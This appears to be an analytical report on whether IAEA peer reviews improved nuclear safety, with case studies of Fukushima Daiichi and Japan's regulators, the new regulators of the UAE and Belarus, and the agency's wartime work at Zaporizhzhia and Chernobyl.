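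About 45 minutes after the earthquake, the tsunami reached 14 to 15 metres above sea level across much of the plant. The main buildings stood at 10 metres and the seawater pumps at 4 metres. The water destroyed the pumps, which carried heat from the reactors to the sea and cooled most of the generators. Eleven of the 12 generators in service failed. Water also flooded the batteries at two of the three reactors and badly damaged the equipment needed to connect an outside power supply. Over the next three days, all three reactors lost cooling and their fuel melted.

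### Whether Japan could have prevented the accident

Acton and Hibbs argue that the accident was preventable. In their view, NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, might have recognized the danger if they had followed international standards, and the plant would have survived if TEPCO had then protected it with well-known engineering measures.

TEPCO originally designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that a 1960 tsunami from Chile reached on the Fukushima coast. In 2002 the company raised its estimate to 5.7 metres, which was above the seawater pumps. NISA did not review the new estimate or update the plant's licence.

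IAEA guidance calls for using historical and prehistoric evidence to protect plants against events that may occur only once in 10,000 years. Japanese researchers had found layers of sediment suggesting that huge tsunamis struck the region about once every 1,000 years. If each of those tsunamis would have flooded the plant, it had about a 4 per cent chance of flooding during its first 40 years (1 − e^−0.04). Such floods would also have been ten times as frequent as the events in the IAEA guidance.

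TEPCO had an even more specific warning. In 2008 it simulated a repeat of the earthquake that caused the most recent of these huge tsunamis, in 869. Preliminary results reportedly showed that the water could rise more than 15 metres above sea level at the plant. The company later said it had doubted the simulation and planned to study it further with Japan's civil engineering society, but the study apparently never happened. TEPCO told NISA about the results on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

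There is good evidence that simple engineering could help. At Tokai-2, a plant about 100 miles further south, the owner was waterproofing two pits that held seawater pumps when the same tsunami arrived. Workers had sealed the gaps around the pipes in one pit but not in the other. Water entered the unsealed pit and disabled a pump, so operators had to shut down the generator it cooled. The sealed pit stayed dry, and the pumps for two more generators kept working. This comparison shows that an inexpensive precaution can determine whether a plant keeps its emergency power, but it can't show whether similar work would have been enough at Fukushima Daiichi.

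The argument about prediction is weaker. Official forecasts were for an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 in the region, so the size of the actual one surprised seismologists. Acton and Hibbs allow for this by saying only that better methods "might" have predicted the disaster. They also rely heavily on interviews, many anonymous, with experts who already knew what had happened.

They also combine IAEA standards with the best practice of individual countries, which makes it harder to judge the value of nonbinding mechanisms. German rules, for example, required extra generators in protected buildings. But many European plants had no alternative way to remove heat if they lost their normal supply of cooling water, and some European experts thought that Fukushima Daiichi probably met the American rules on coping with a loss of power. A plant could therefore have met the rules of another advanced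 nuclear country and still been vulnerable. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that IAEA guidance on floods would probably have led TEPCO to recognize that its defences were too low.

The Japanese inquiries broadly agreed that the failure was human. The Associated Press' *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016) reports that government, parliamentary and private investigations blamed complacency, collusion, poor crisis management and a failure to keep up with international standards. Acton and Hibbs quote the interim report of a government-appointed committee under the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, which found that neither TEPCO nor the regulators had prepared for a tsunami larger than the plant was designed to withstand. The committee also found that no tsunami experts had helped write the tsunami clauses in Japan's 2006 earthquake guidelines.

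### Whether foreign reviewers examined the danger

The IAEA's first guide to flooding at coastal plants, published in 1983, called for computer modelling of tsunamis. In its 2003 guide, the IAEA told operators to consider every way a tsunami could cause damage. The Japanese method considered only how high the water would rise, not other dangers such as the debris it carried. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, the IAEA launched a project on assessing tsunami hazards. Japan and the United States were its main supporters, so Japan was helping to develop methods that it had not yet applied at Fukushima Daiichi.

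Japanese experts also knew about a near miss in France. In December 1999 a storm flooded two reactors at the Blayais plant and caused a partial loss of power. French regulators ordered every nuclear plant in the country to reassess its flood defences, and the resulting work took seven years and cost 110 million euros. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, to which Japan belongs, studied the flood between 1999 and 2001. Japanese officials told Acton and Hibbs that their country's experts knew about Blayais but did not rigorously re-examine flood protection at home.

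None of the review mechanisms appears to have checked TEPCO's tsunami estimate for Fukushima Daiichi before the accident. The 2007 IRRS report does not mention tsunamis or flooding, and its list of reference standards includes none on choosing or assessing sites. OSART missions and WANO reviews focus on how a plant is run, and the Convention's review meetings do not examine individual plants.

On 16 July 2007, 18 days after reviewers from the IAEA mission visited Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, an earthquake shook the plant harder than its design allowed for. The mission's report, issued that December, covers only what the team had examined and doesn't mention the earthquake.

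The criticism that the review missed the tsunami hazard is partly fair. The team's job was to review Japan's regulations, not to estimate tsunami heights, and it concluded that the regulations "cover all aspects of the safety for nuclear power plants". But the Nuclear Safety Commission's basic design guide, last updated in 1990, did not specifically mention tsunamis. The Commission's 2006 earthquake guidelines mentioned them only in a loosely worded clause on tsunamis that "could be appropriately postulated". Reviewers could have found this gap without visiting a plant, by comparing the Japanese guides with the IAEA's own.

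Another interpretation is that reviewers found real weaknesses and Japan ignored them. The inspection system is the clearest case. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who helped the 2016 team, told reporters that the 2007 mission had raised the problem but Japan never acted. This is one official's summary, and in 2007 NISA was already trying to work around the law by letting inspectors make observations outside the set periods. But the 2016 reviewers found the inspection rules too rigid, which supports his account. It is unclear whether Japan hosted a follow-up to the 2007 mission. The IAEA later called the 2016 mission the "initial" one, so the 2020 follow-up judged progress only on the newer findings.

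Acting on the 2007 inspection advice would probably not have prevented the accident, because inspectors with free access to the plant would still have been enforcing weak tsunami rules. The advice to learn from foreign plants was more relevant because it could have led Japan to reconsider the lessons of Blayais. Japan had less than four years to act on it before the tsunami, and the French upgrades took seven years. But some protection was possible in that time. In April 2011, the Chubu Electric Power Company began preparing to build an 18-metre sea wall at its Hamaoka plant and expected to finish it by the end of 2012.

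A six-day mission to a regulator's headquarters probably could not have found the danger, but other kinds of outside review might have. In May and June 2011, an IAEA fact-finding team spent nine days in Japan and noticed that TEPCO's calculation of how high the water would rise seemed to ignore the detailed layout of the plant. The team knew where to look by then, but TEPCO still did not tell it about the 2008 simulation. Foreign experts can spot a poor calculation if a company shows it to them, but a voluntary review gives them little chance of finding one that the company withholds.

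The second interpretation has the most support, although the reviewers share some of the blame. They correctly saw that Japan was slow to learn from other countries. But they also approved of the regulator's independence and the coverage of its rules, so a government that wanted to change neither could cite their report in its defence.

### The new regulator and the same advice

Japan created the NRA in September 2012. In January 2016 it hosted a 12-day mission of 19 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff, according to the IAEA (2016). Philippe Jamet, a French regulator who had given the IAEA's closing remarks at the end of the 2007 mission, led the team. The team found that the NRA had shown independence and transparency, and praised it for quickly adding the accident's lessons on natural hazards and severe accidents to its rules.

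The law on inspections had hardly changed since the accident. Jamet told reporters that it was too complex and rigid for inspectors to react quickly, and that they "should be allowed to go where they want". The team made 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions.

Four years later, Ramzi Jammal returned to Japan with a team to check on progress. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to Japan* (2020) says that the government had since amended the relevant laws and given the NRA more resources. When the mission ended, the IAEA (2020) reported that inspectors could now make unannounced visits at any time.

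| Issue | 2007 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's independence | Judged adequate, though the law could be clearer | Praised | No new finding |
| Inspectors' powers | Should be able to inspect at any time | Law still too rigid | Unannounced inspections at any time |
| Accidents beyond a plant's design | No legal rules, and a suggestion to keep developing an approach | Praise for new rules | No new finding |
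| Staff skills | Needed better training and a workforce plan | Still needed strengthening | Better training and qualification programmes |

The follow-up team closed 10 of the 13 recommendations and 12 of the 13 suggestions. It also made five new recommendations and one new suggestion, all on radiation protection for workers or the transport of radioactive material, which left Japan with eight recommendations and two suggestions to address. Jammal said putting the new inspection system into effect remained a challenge. The closures show that Japan had changed its rules, but they do not yet show that its inspectors were finding more faults.

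The mission also did not cover current work at Fukushima Daiichi or emergency preparations outside plants. The omission of off-site preparations matters because the off-site emergency headquarters was badly underprepared for the 2011 accident, and officials had to evacuate it.

### How much the reviews contributed

The accident explains most of the improvement. Japan had replaced NISA with an independent regulator, the NRA, and adopted new rules on natural hazards before any team came to review the NRA. It had begun to strengthen its plants long before that. Shortly after the accident, NISA ordered companies to build sea walls at least 15 metres high around their coastal plants. Japanese experts told Acton and Hibbs that this was a response to political pressure and not based on a calculation for each site. Japan would hardly have needed a review to start these reforms, although the IAEA's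 standards may have influenced their content.

The change to inspections is better evidence that a review helped. Japan had not rewritten its inspection law in the almost five years between the accident and the 2016 mission, but the government changed it within four years of the mission. The NRA may have planned to seek the change anyway once it had finished its new safety rules, and its chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, accepted the criticism immediately. Still, the mission gave him outside support for a reform that needed the government's help.

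The reviewers also directed their advice better the second time. In 2007 they had told NISA to ensure that its inspectors could work at any time, although the restrictions were in a law that NISA could not change by itself. In 2016 they told the Japanese authorities to amend the law. The new regulator and the memory of the accident probably mattered more than this change in wording, but other missions could easily copy the improvement.

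Other advice changed little. In 2020 Jammal encouraged the NRA to talk more often with the companies it regulates, and said this would not compromise its independence. The 2007 team had given NISA similar advice. Frequent contact can help a regulator understand a plant, but a team that recommends it should also check whether the regulator challenges what companies say.

### The falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

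Chubu Electric once strengthened its Hamaoka plant against earthquakes without being ordered to by regulators, when it raised its estimate of the shaking the plant might face. Later, to restart two reactors there, the company had to show the NRA how strongly an earthquake might shake the site. It said it had collected 20 sets of seismic data at random and chosen one close to the average. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it had in fact asked a contractor to pick favourable data from more than 1,000 sets, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

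In about 2018, Chubu Electric began deliberately choosing data that differed from the average, as Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric HQ Inspection Starts over N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026) reported. This was between the IAEA's 2016 mission and its 2020 follow-up. The NRA approved the company's estimate in September 2023 and learned of the deception only in February 2025, from a whistleblower, according to RTHK (2026). The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called it "a fabrication of screening data", as Adnkronos' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud* reported. The NRA's independence and stronger inspection powers had not been enough for it to detect the fabrication.

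Whistleblowers had exposed similar misconduct before. After a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel plant in 1999, Japan set up a legal channel for nuclear workers to report problems directly to the regulator. By 2007 the channel had received about 36 reports, some of which revealed falsified data, including at TEPCO. IAEA reviewers praised the system that year and urged NISA to keep it.

The next IRRS mission began on 26 January 2026, the day the NRA started inspecting Chubu Electric's headquarters. It ended on 6 February, and the IAEA sent Japan its report on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). Japan told the IAEA's board that the team had found a highly independent regulator with clear leadership and a strong focus on safety, and that Japan had begun to make improvements based on the team's advice, according to a statement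 by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna.

Advocates of lighter regulation have used IRRS advice too. In 2026, JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry body, described proposals to match the strictness of regulation to the level of risk. It said an IRRS mission had already raised this approach. The proposals also include longer intervals between periodic inspections, based on risk assessments.

It is unclear whether the 2026 team examined the Hamaoka case. An IRRS mission would not normally check a company's earthquake calculations. But reviewers could reasonably ask how the NRA approved an estimate without discovering how the company had selected its data, and whether the NRA has since checked other plants for the same practice.

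## New nuclear states that built regulators on IAEA guidance

IAEA reviewers criticized Japan's inspection law in 2007, and the government took more than eight years to change it. A country building its first reactor has fewer old rules to replace and usually little expertise of its own, so IAEA guidance should make more difference there. The United Arab Emirates and Belarus are good test cases because both started their programmes in the late 2000s, hosted several IAEA missions and had a reactor running by the end of 2021.

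### The Milestones guidance and the missions that check it

The IAEA's *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* sets out three milestones and the work a country should finish before each. At the first, the country is ready to decide whether to build a plant; at the second, to start construction; and at the third, to commission and operate a reactor. According to the IAEA's *Milestones Approach*, the government has overall responsibility for safety and the country needs a competent, independent regulator.

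The IAEA checks a country's progress through the Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR). The country first evaluates itself on 19 issues. IAEA staff and outside experts then read its documents, interview officials and make recommendations. The country also writes an action plan. Jordan hosted the first INIR mission in 2009, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

A state that requests an INIR mission commits itself to a follow-up after 18 to 30 months, according to the IAEA. Few states seem to have kept that commitment. The IAEA's *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review* reports 25 main missions and only five follow-ups by 2020, though some hosts weren't yet due for one. Thirteen of the 25 went to countries still deciding whether to build, and ten to countries preparing for construction. Only the Emirates and Belarus had hosted a mission on their readiness to operate a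 plant.

An INIR mission does not pass or fail a country. The IAEA's *Mission Report on the Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)* (2018), on the United Arab Emirates, cautions against treating its findings as an endorsement or a certificate. In Engineering News' *IAEA helps African countries develop their proposals, plans and projects* (2016), Mikhail Chudakov, an IAEA deputy director general, likewise said that the agency "is not a judge" of whether a country is ready, and added that it also promotes peaceful nuclear energy. The Convention on Nuclear Safety tells states to keep promotion and regulation apart, but the IAEA does not fully separate its own promotion and review work. The host's action plan also becomes the basis for further IAEA help, according to the IAEA, so the agency is reviewing a programme it expects to keep assisting.

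### The Emirates' law and its hired regulators

In April 2008 the United Arab Emirates published a nuclear policy that promised to conform to IAEA standards. A law of September 2009 created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR). The government had sent a draft of the law to the IAEA, France, South Korea, Russia and the United States and used their comments in the final text, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011).

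The law requires FANR to take account of international standards, including the IAEA's, when it writes its own rules. This is weaker than requiring FANR to follow them, but it still gives IAEA advice a legal force that the IAEA could not have given it.

Formally, FANR is very independent. It belongs to no ministry, and its board alone decides whether to grant, suspend or revoke a licence. Its chairman sends an annual report to the Minister of Presidential Affairs, who has no direct responsibility for energy policy. The Emirates gave its regulator a basis in law three months before it chose a reactor supplier, while India did so only in 2025, after running reactors for decades. However, a company refused a licence by FANR could appeal only to the board that had refused it, so the reviewers suggested allowing appeals to an outside body.

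FANR had 128 staff in September 2011 and many vacancies. Its nuclear safety department had 27 people and planned to have 48 by the end of 2013. FANR filled most senior posts with foreigners from countries with long-established regulators, and recruited young Emiratis to learn from them. Consultants did half the work of reviewing the application to build the plant, about 18 person-years, but FANR staff wrote the final safety evaluations. The reviewers thought the arrangement adequate for the time being but called the high proportion of expatriates a "vulnerability" and suggested setting targets for training Emiratis.

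The reviewers also asked whether FANR could grow fast enough to keep up with the plant's owner, the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), and how people would react if FANR caused a delay. Senior managers assured them that safety would come first, and the team judged FANR's independence satisfactory. But no such conflict had happened yet, and the assurance came from the people whose independence was in question. Reviewers had also approved of the Japanese regulator's independence in 2007.

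### How much of FANR came from the IAEA

The best evidence of the IAEA's influence dates from before FANR existed. In 2006 an IAEA mission on radiation safety found that a 2002 law had not clearly defined the roles of five separate regulators. The 2009 law transferred their work to FANR. The government also began work on its nuclear policy in 2006, and it would have needed a regulator for its reactors regardless of the mission's findings. But it could have left the old regulators in charge of hospitals and industrial radiation sources, so the IAEA's criticism probably contributed to the merger.

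Other countries had more influence on the detailed rules for reactors. FANR drew heavily on guidance from the American regulator, the NRC, as well as the IAEA's. In December 2009 ENEC chose a group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation to build four reactors, in a deal GAO valued at $20 billion. South Korea's nuclear rules resemble American ones, and the reviewers said this had "greatly facilitated" FANR's work. FANR also had an agreement with South Korea's nuclear safety institute, which already knew the design and had a system for learning from faults at Korean plants.

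The Emirates also had the money to hire experienced foreign regulators and three groups of consultants. A poorer country could copy the law and the IAEA standards but might not be able to afford that help. The IAEA outlined what a regulator should be and checked the Emirates' progress against that outline, but most of the working expertise came from people and institutions that already regulated reactors elsewhere.

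ENEC also expected South Koreans to make up 50 to 75 per cent of the plant's operators for at least ten years. The high availability of the Emirates' reactors may therefore reflect Korean experience as much as FANR's oversight.

### What changed after the Emirates' reviews

The United Arab Emirates has hosted at least eleven IAEA missions since 2006. The missions listed in *UAE Hosts IAEA Occupational Radiation Protection Appraisal Service mission* (2015) include a review of its accounting for nuclear material and another of its emergency preparedness. In 2011 the IAEA's IRRS team counted the country's "extensive use" of peer review as a good practice, so the IAEA was praising the use of its own missions.

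When the IRRS team returned in early 2015, the Emirates had addressed 43 of the 48 findings, according to the IAEA. One of the remaining gaps was a national policy on radioactive waste. In 2011 reviewers had asked the government to finish it "in the shortest timeframe", and officials had expected to send it to the cabinet in 2012. The government also had to finish a system of fines to strengthen FANR's enforcement. FANR could already suspend a licence, but that is a drastic response to an ordinary fault, especially at a state-funded project.

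A 2017 mission to the Barakah plant found that the operator needed to supervise contractors' maintenance work better and keep closer track of the builder's design changes, according to World Nuclear News' *UAE nuclear operator committed to safety, says IAEA*. Without that tracking, staff might have worked from procedures that did not match the plant as built. Finding these problems before the first reactor started was useful, though FANR may already have raised them.

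### Belarus puts its regulator inside a ministry

Belarus created its regulator, Gosatomnadzor, by presidential decree in 2007 and passed a law on atomic energy in 2008. Gosatomnadzor is a department of the Ministry of Emergency Situations. The president appoints its head on the minister's advice, and the ministry issues the licences, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Belarus* (2016). The energy ministry is responsible for the plant, according to the IAEA's first infrastructure review (2013). Belarus therefore met the Convention's requirement to separate the regulator from the body promoting nuclear power, but this did not make Gosatomnadzor independent of the government, which wanted the plant finished.

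Gosatomnadzor began with 39 staff. In 2013 the government increased its staff positions to 82 and opened an inspection office at the plant. The IAEA had finalized its infrastructure review that January, but construction began the same year and would have required more inspectors even without the review. About half the new recruits came straight from university.

Belarus had no nuclear power programme to reform, but some of its general administrative rules conflicted with IAEA standards. The 2016 reviewers found that these older rules limited what the regulator could do. A presidential decree on licensing gave the ministry one year to decide on a nuclear facility, however complicated the application. Inspectors needed a specific reason, such as an incident, to arrive unannounced, although the limits on inspections seem to have been looser at nuclear facilities than elsewhere. The reviewers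 recommended more flexibility on both the deadline and inspections.

Gosatomnadzor worked around the deadline by licensing construction in stages. It could let builders prepare the foundations, for example, while it reviewed the rest of the plant. This suggests that its staff took the review seriously, but each completed stage makes it more expensive to refuse the next. FANR similarly granted a limited construction licence in July 2010, more than five months before ENEC applied for the full one.

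Expertise was another problem. Gosatomnadzor's main source of technical advice was Sosny, a state research institute that also advised the plant's operator, though on different subjects. The reviewers found gaps in its knowledge and recommended that the government secure better technical support for the regulator.

### What the follow-up team accepted in Belarus

In December 2021 a smaller team closed 22 of the 25 recommendations and 18 of the 20 suggestions, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Mission to Belarus* (2021). Belarus had made some substantial changes, including a 2019 law that clarified which ministry regulated what and a system of technical support organizations for the regulator.

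Other changes were unfinished. The team closed three of the first four recommendations, all addressed to the government, based on "progress made and confidence", the same wording that reviewers used in India. One depended on a draft nuclear safety law and another on a draft waste strategy. The third was to establish a way to pay for dismantling all nuclear and radiation facilities, but Belarus had created a legal basis for doing so only at its power plant.

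A host can sometimes satisfy reviewers with a small change, as happened with the suggestion about independence. In 2016, reviewers worried that the emergencies ministry and the health ministry each ran some facilities that they also regulated, and suggested that the government consider stronger safeguards. By 2021, each ministry had divided the two roles between different deputy ministers, and the team closed the suggestion. This reduces the conflict of interest, although the deputies in each ministry still report to the same minister.

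Reviewers had also suggested that Belarus join the international system for reporting nuclear incidents. Gosatomnadzor joined in 2019, and the follow-up team closed that suggestion too, although the regulator had not yet begun to use the system fully.

| | United Arab Emirates | Belarus |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's position | Separate authority with its own board | Department of a ministry |
| Who issues licences | The regulator's board | The ministry |
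| Staff | 128 in 2011 | 39 posts in 2007, 82 from 2013 |
| Main outside expertise | Foreign employees and consultants | A state institute that also advised the operator |
| Reactor supplier | South Korea | Russia |
| Findings closed or addressed at follow-up | 43 of 48 (90 per cent) | 40 of 45 (89 per cent) |

The closure rates are almost identical, although the two regulators have very different legal positions and one might find it harder than the other to stop a reactor.

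### Russian supply and the European stress test

Russia built and commissioned the two Belarusian reactors, so much of the plant's safety depends on Russian design and construction. Two of the 16 outside experts on the 2016 review team were Russian regulators, and one of them returned for the 2021 review. South Korea and the United States each had one expert on the 2011 team in the Emirates. Such experts know the design or the rules on which the host based its own, but they may be reluctant to criticize a project their country is selling or a system it helped build.

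Besides relying on Russia, Gosatomnadzor had cooperation agreements with regulators in Ukraine, Hungary and the Nordic countries, and with technical organizations in France and Germany. It trained staff partly through projects run by the IAEA and the European Union. These other sources of help make it hard to credit any improvement in its skills to the missions alone.

Belarus also agreed to a European "stress test", a reassessment of how well a plant would withstand extreme events such as earthquakes and floods. The EU couldn't order one because Belarus isn't a member, but the plant is near the border with Lithuania, an EU country, so its neighbours had a direct interest in the result. Belarus based its rules for the test on the specification of the European regulators' group, ENSREG. The operator was due to finish its assessment by the end of 2017, and Gosatomnadzor was to prepare a national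 report.

This check is more relevant to severe accidents than a review of the regulator, because it covers a particular plant's hazards and backup systems. But it was slow. In 2021 Gosatomnadzor and ENSREG were still finalizing plans for a European visit to the plant, according to NucNet's *Government Approves Implementation of IAEA Review Recommendations* (2021). By then Russian engineers were already commissioning the reactors.

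### Whether these regulators could stop a plant

A state can make its nuclear regulator independent in law without letting it act independently. IAEA missions are better at checking the law, since reviewers can read it but may never see the regulator defy its government. For example, the IAEA's *Report of the INIR Phase 3 Mission to Belarus* (2020) calls the Belarusian regulator independent, but also advises the country to reconsider how it uses expert organizations.

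The project's delays offer some, though ambiguous, evidence that FANR had real power. ENEC planned to begin commercial operation in May 2017, but the first reactor started only in 2020, according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *IAEA commends UAE nuclear plant's operational safety*. FANR may have held the project back, or the operator may not have been ready. There is some support for the second explanation. According to the IAEA, an infrastructure mission in mid-2018, a year after the original date, found that the operator still had preparations to complete. In either case, the Emirates did not start the reactor on schedule with that work unfinished.

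In 2016 Belarus planned to begin operation within two years. It also missed its target, but its reactor still started before the regulator was fully ready. The 2016 team had told the government to ensure effective oversight before the plant entered service. When the follow-up team arrived in December 2021, the first reactor was running and the new nuclear safety law was still a draft. The team also encouraged Gosatomnadzor to improve its staff's skills in inspecting an operating plant and judging outside experts' work. The missions had helped Belarus strengthen its regulator, but the IAEA's procedure included no way to delay the reactor's start until the improvements were made.

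## IAEA staff at Zaporizhzhia and Chernobyl during the war

Russian troops seized the Chernobyl site on 24 February 2022, the first day of their invasion of Ukraine, and left about five weeks later. In early March they took the Zaporizhzhia plant in south-eastern Ukraine, Europe's largest nuclear plant, which Ukraine owns and Russia still occupies. The IAEA has had staff there since 1 September 2022, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA ceasefire enables Zaporizhzhia power line repairs*. By early 2023 it also had staff at Chernobyl and Ukraine's three other nuclear plants.

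The IAEA's wartime work in Ukraine has little in common with a peacetime review. The OSART teams that Ukraine hosted before the war looked for faults that a plant's own managers could fix. The main dangers at Zaporizhzhia are drones, shelling and broken power lines, which no plant manager can prevent. Ukraine asked for the IAEA's help, but Russia controls access to the plant and doesn't accept that it belongs to Ukraine. The case therefore tests whether an agency that can't compel anyone is still useful when the two sides agree on almost nothing. It can't show whether reviews improve plants in peacetime.

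The existing rules were also poorly suited to war. States designed the international nuclear security framework to stop criminals and other non-state groups, not armies, as Fedchenko (2023) points out in *Nuclear Security During Armed Conflict*.

### The seven pillars and the limits on IAEA staff

On 2 March 2022 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, set out seven "pillars" for judging nuclear safety and security in a war. In the NEA's summary, a site must be physically intact, and its safety and security equipment must work. Its staff must be able to do their jobs and make decisions without undue pressure. It also needs secure power from the grid, uninterrupted supplies and transport, radiation monitoring and emergency arrangements, and reliable communication with its regulator. In May 2023 Grossi gave the UN Security Council five further principles for Zaporizhzhia, including that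 neither side should attack the plant or use it as a base for heavy weapons.

The pillars give a small team a checklist, but they measure danger only crudely. In *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025), the IAEA judged six of the seven partly or fully compromised at Zaporizhzhia between June and August 2025. The plant has lost outside power far more often since then, but the number of compromised pillars could rise by only one.

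The IAEA's teams are small. In that period the agency had up to 14 people in Ukraine at a time, or about three per site. They walk around the plants, question managers and report what they see. The agency also publishes regular updates and sends equipment. It had delivered 31 shipments worth over €15.6 million to Ukraine since November 2024, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear energy watchdog chief raises ‘serious’ safety concerns over sites in Ukraine* (2025).

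At Zaporizhzhia, IAEA staff see only what Russia allows. In September 2024 the IAEA's member states called on Russia to give the team "unrestricted and timely access" and to share information openly. A year later, the IAEA reported that restrictions on access and information still limited its ability to assess the plant impartially and to check whether the two sides were observing the five principles. A new team normally arrives about every two months, but fighting has delayed some rotations, and the plant's Russian management says that visits need Russia's agreement.

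Russia has also ignored larger requests:

- In September 2022 the IAEA urged both sides to set up a protection zone around the plant, as TRT World's *What are the IAEA's 7 recommendations for nuclear safety in Ukraine?* reported. No zone exists, and Russia refuses to demilitarize the site.
- In March 2024 the agency's board complained that Russia had not heeded its earlier calls to withdraw its personnel, and repeated the demand.
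- The EU has called on Russia to release plant employees, and says that its treatment of them "directly" violates the pillar on undue pressure (European Union, *EU Statement on Item 6*).

### Power losses and local ceasefires

All six reactors at Zaporizhzhia are shut down, but their fuel still needs cooling, and the pumps need electricity. The electricity comes from Ukrainian-held territory across the Dnipro river, through a main 750-kilovolt line called Dniprovska and a 330-kilovolt backup called Ferosplavna-1. If both fail, the plant depends on 19 diesel generators.

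The danger is less immediate than it was at Fukushima Daiichi, because Zaporizhzhia's fuel has had years to cool. During a power loss in November 2026, staff switched off all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors to save diesel. Temperatures rose but stayed within normal limits, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). But the pumps still have to run periodically, so running out of diesel would eventually put the plant in serious danger.

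The table shows five of the 28 complete losses of outside power that the IAEA had counted by the end of November 2026. Its sources are Dovhaniuk's *A local ceasefire has begun at ZNPP*, the IAEA's *Update 348*, UNIAN's *Russia has proposed a local ceasefire around the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* and World Nuclear News.

| Loss began | Time without outside power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
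| 23 September 2025 | One month | Crews repaired lines during local ceasefires |
| 26 April 2026 | About an hour | Backup line reconnected |
| 20 August 2026 | 18 days | Crews repaired the backup line during a ceasefire |
| 8 November 2026 | More than 12 hours | Backup line reconnected |
| 25 November 2026 | Continuing on 1 December | IAEA seeking another ceasefire |

The power loss in autumn 2025 was the tenth of the war and the longest. Dovhaniuk, writing for a Ukrainian news site, blames Russian shelling. Power returned only after the IAEA agreed ceasefire zones with both sides so that crews could work safely, according to Infokava's *Russia proposes local ceasefire near Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant*.

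The plant lost off-site power on 20 August 2026, when fighting north of the river cut the backup line. The main line was already out of service. By early September the plant was running low on diesel, and the IAEA warned that it could lose all power within days. A ceasefire that Grossi had negotiated took effect on Saturday 5 September. After mine clearance, Ukrainian technicians repaired the line while an IAEA team watched, finishing on Monday 7 September.

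These repairs are among the most direct evidence that an organization that can't compel states reduced a nuclear risk. Crews couldn't safely reach the line during the fighting, and they fixed it within three days once the fighting stopped. No national reform was under way that could explain the result. The main doubt is whether Russia and Ukraine would have agreed to stop shooting without the IAEA, since neither gains from an accident.

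The two sides' statements don't settle whether the ceasefire depended on the IAEA. Energoatom, Ukraine's nuclear operator, credited its engineers and "an agreed local ceasefire", while the plant's Russian-run management said only that its systems were back to normal (World Nuclear News, *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days*, 2026). Most public information about the negotiations comes from Grossi, who has claimed an "essential role" for the agency in minimizing the risk of an accident (IAEA, *Update 342*). "Essential" may be too strong, because another mediator might have arranged the ceasefire. But a ceasefire needs an observer both armies will accept, and the IAEA already had people on the site.

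Most power losses also ended without a ceasefire. The IAEA had arranged eight ceasefires by November 2026, and many outages were short. Its help seems to matter most in long outages, when the damage is on the front line and diesel for the backup generators is running low.

The repairs often don't last, or don't restore a working connection. The sixth ceasefire, in June 2026, was meant to bring back the main line, which had been out of service since March. Technicians from both sides took part, according to *Ceasefire takes effect near Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant to enable repair work* (Butun, 2026). Grossi said the repair had taken months of negotiation, followed by mine clearance and work on high pylons across the river. The crews fixed the line, but it still had no power because fighting had badly damaged a substation more than 100 kilometres away, according to *IAEA says key power line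 at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant repaired* (Eruygur, 2026). Grossi also said he was "disappointed" after fighting destroyed a transformer that crews had repaired during a ceasefire.

Zaporizhzhia's power supply has become much less reliable. By the IAEA's count, the plant lost all off-site power nine times in the first 40 months of the war and 19 more times in the next 17 months. Because the fighting intensified in that later period, the increase doesn't show that the ceasefires for repairing power lines failed, but it does show that repairing a line gives the plant little protection against the next attack.

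### The strike on Chernobyl's shelter

On 14 February 2025, a drone hit Chernobyl's New Safe Confinement, the steel arch that covers the reactor destroyed in 1986. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The strike badly damaged the arch but caused no radioactive release. IAEA staff had been living at the site for about two years by then, but their presence did not prevent the strike.

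The IAEA contributed after the strike by assessing the damage. A mission in late 2025 found that the arch had lost its main safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material, according to Dawn's *IAEA says Russian strike damaged Chernobyl’s radiation shield*. It found no permanent damage to the load-bearing structure or the monitoring systems. Ukraine and its donors could tell from these findings that the arch needed urgent work but was not about to collapse. Workers had made limited repairs to the roof, and the IAEA expected further temporary repairs in 2026 to restore confinement. Full restoration would have to wait until the war ended.

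The attacks have continued. In 2026 a drone landed at a storage site in the Chernobyl exclusion zone, a few hundred metres from containers of spent fuel, according to Euromaidan Press' *IAEA documents military activity near all Ukraine’s nuclear sites*. In an update that November, the IAEA listed 91 drone alerts at Chernobyl and said some drones had come within 100 metres of the same storage site.

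### Whether the presence helps

There is little evidence for the argument that keeping foreign observers at the plants makes soldiers more careful. Besides the strike on Chernobyl's arch, a drone hit the turbine hall of Zaporizhzhia's Unit 6 on 30 May 2026, while an IAEA team was at the plant. There might have been more attacks without the observers, but nobody can measure that, and both armies have their own reasons to avoid a radioactive release.

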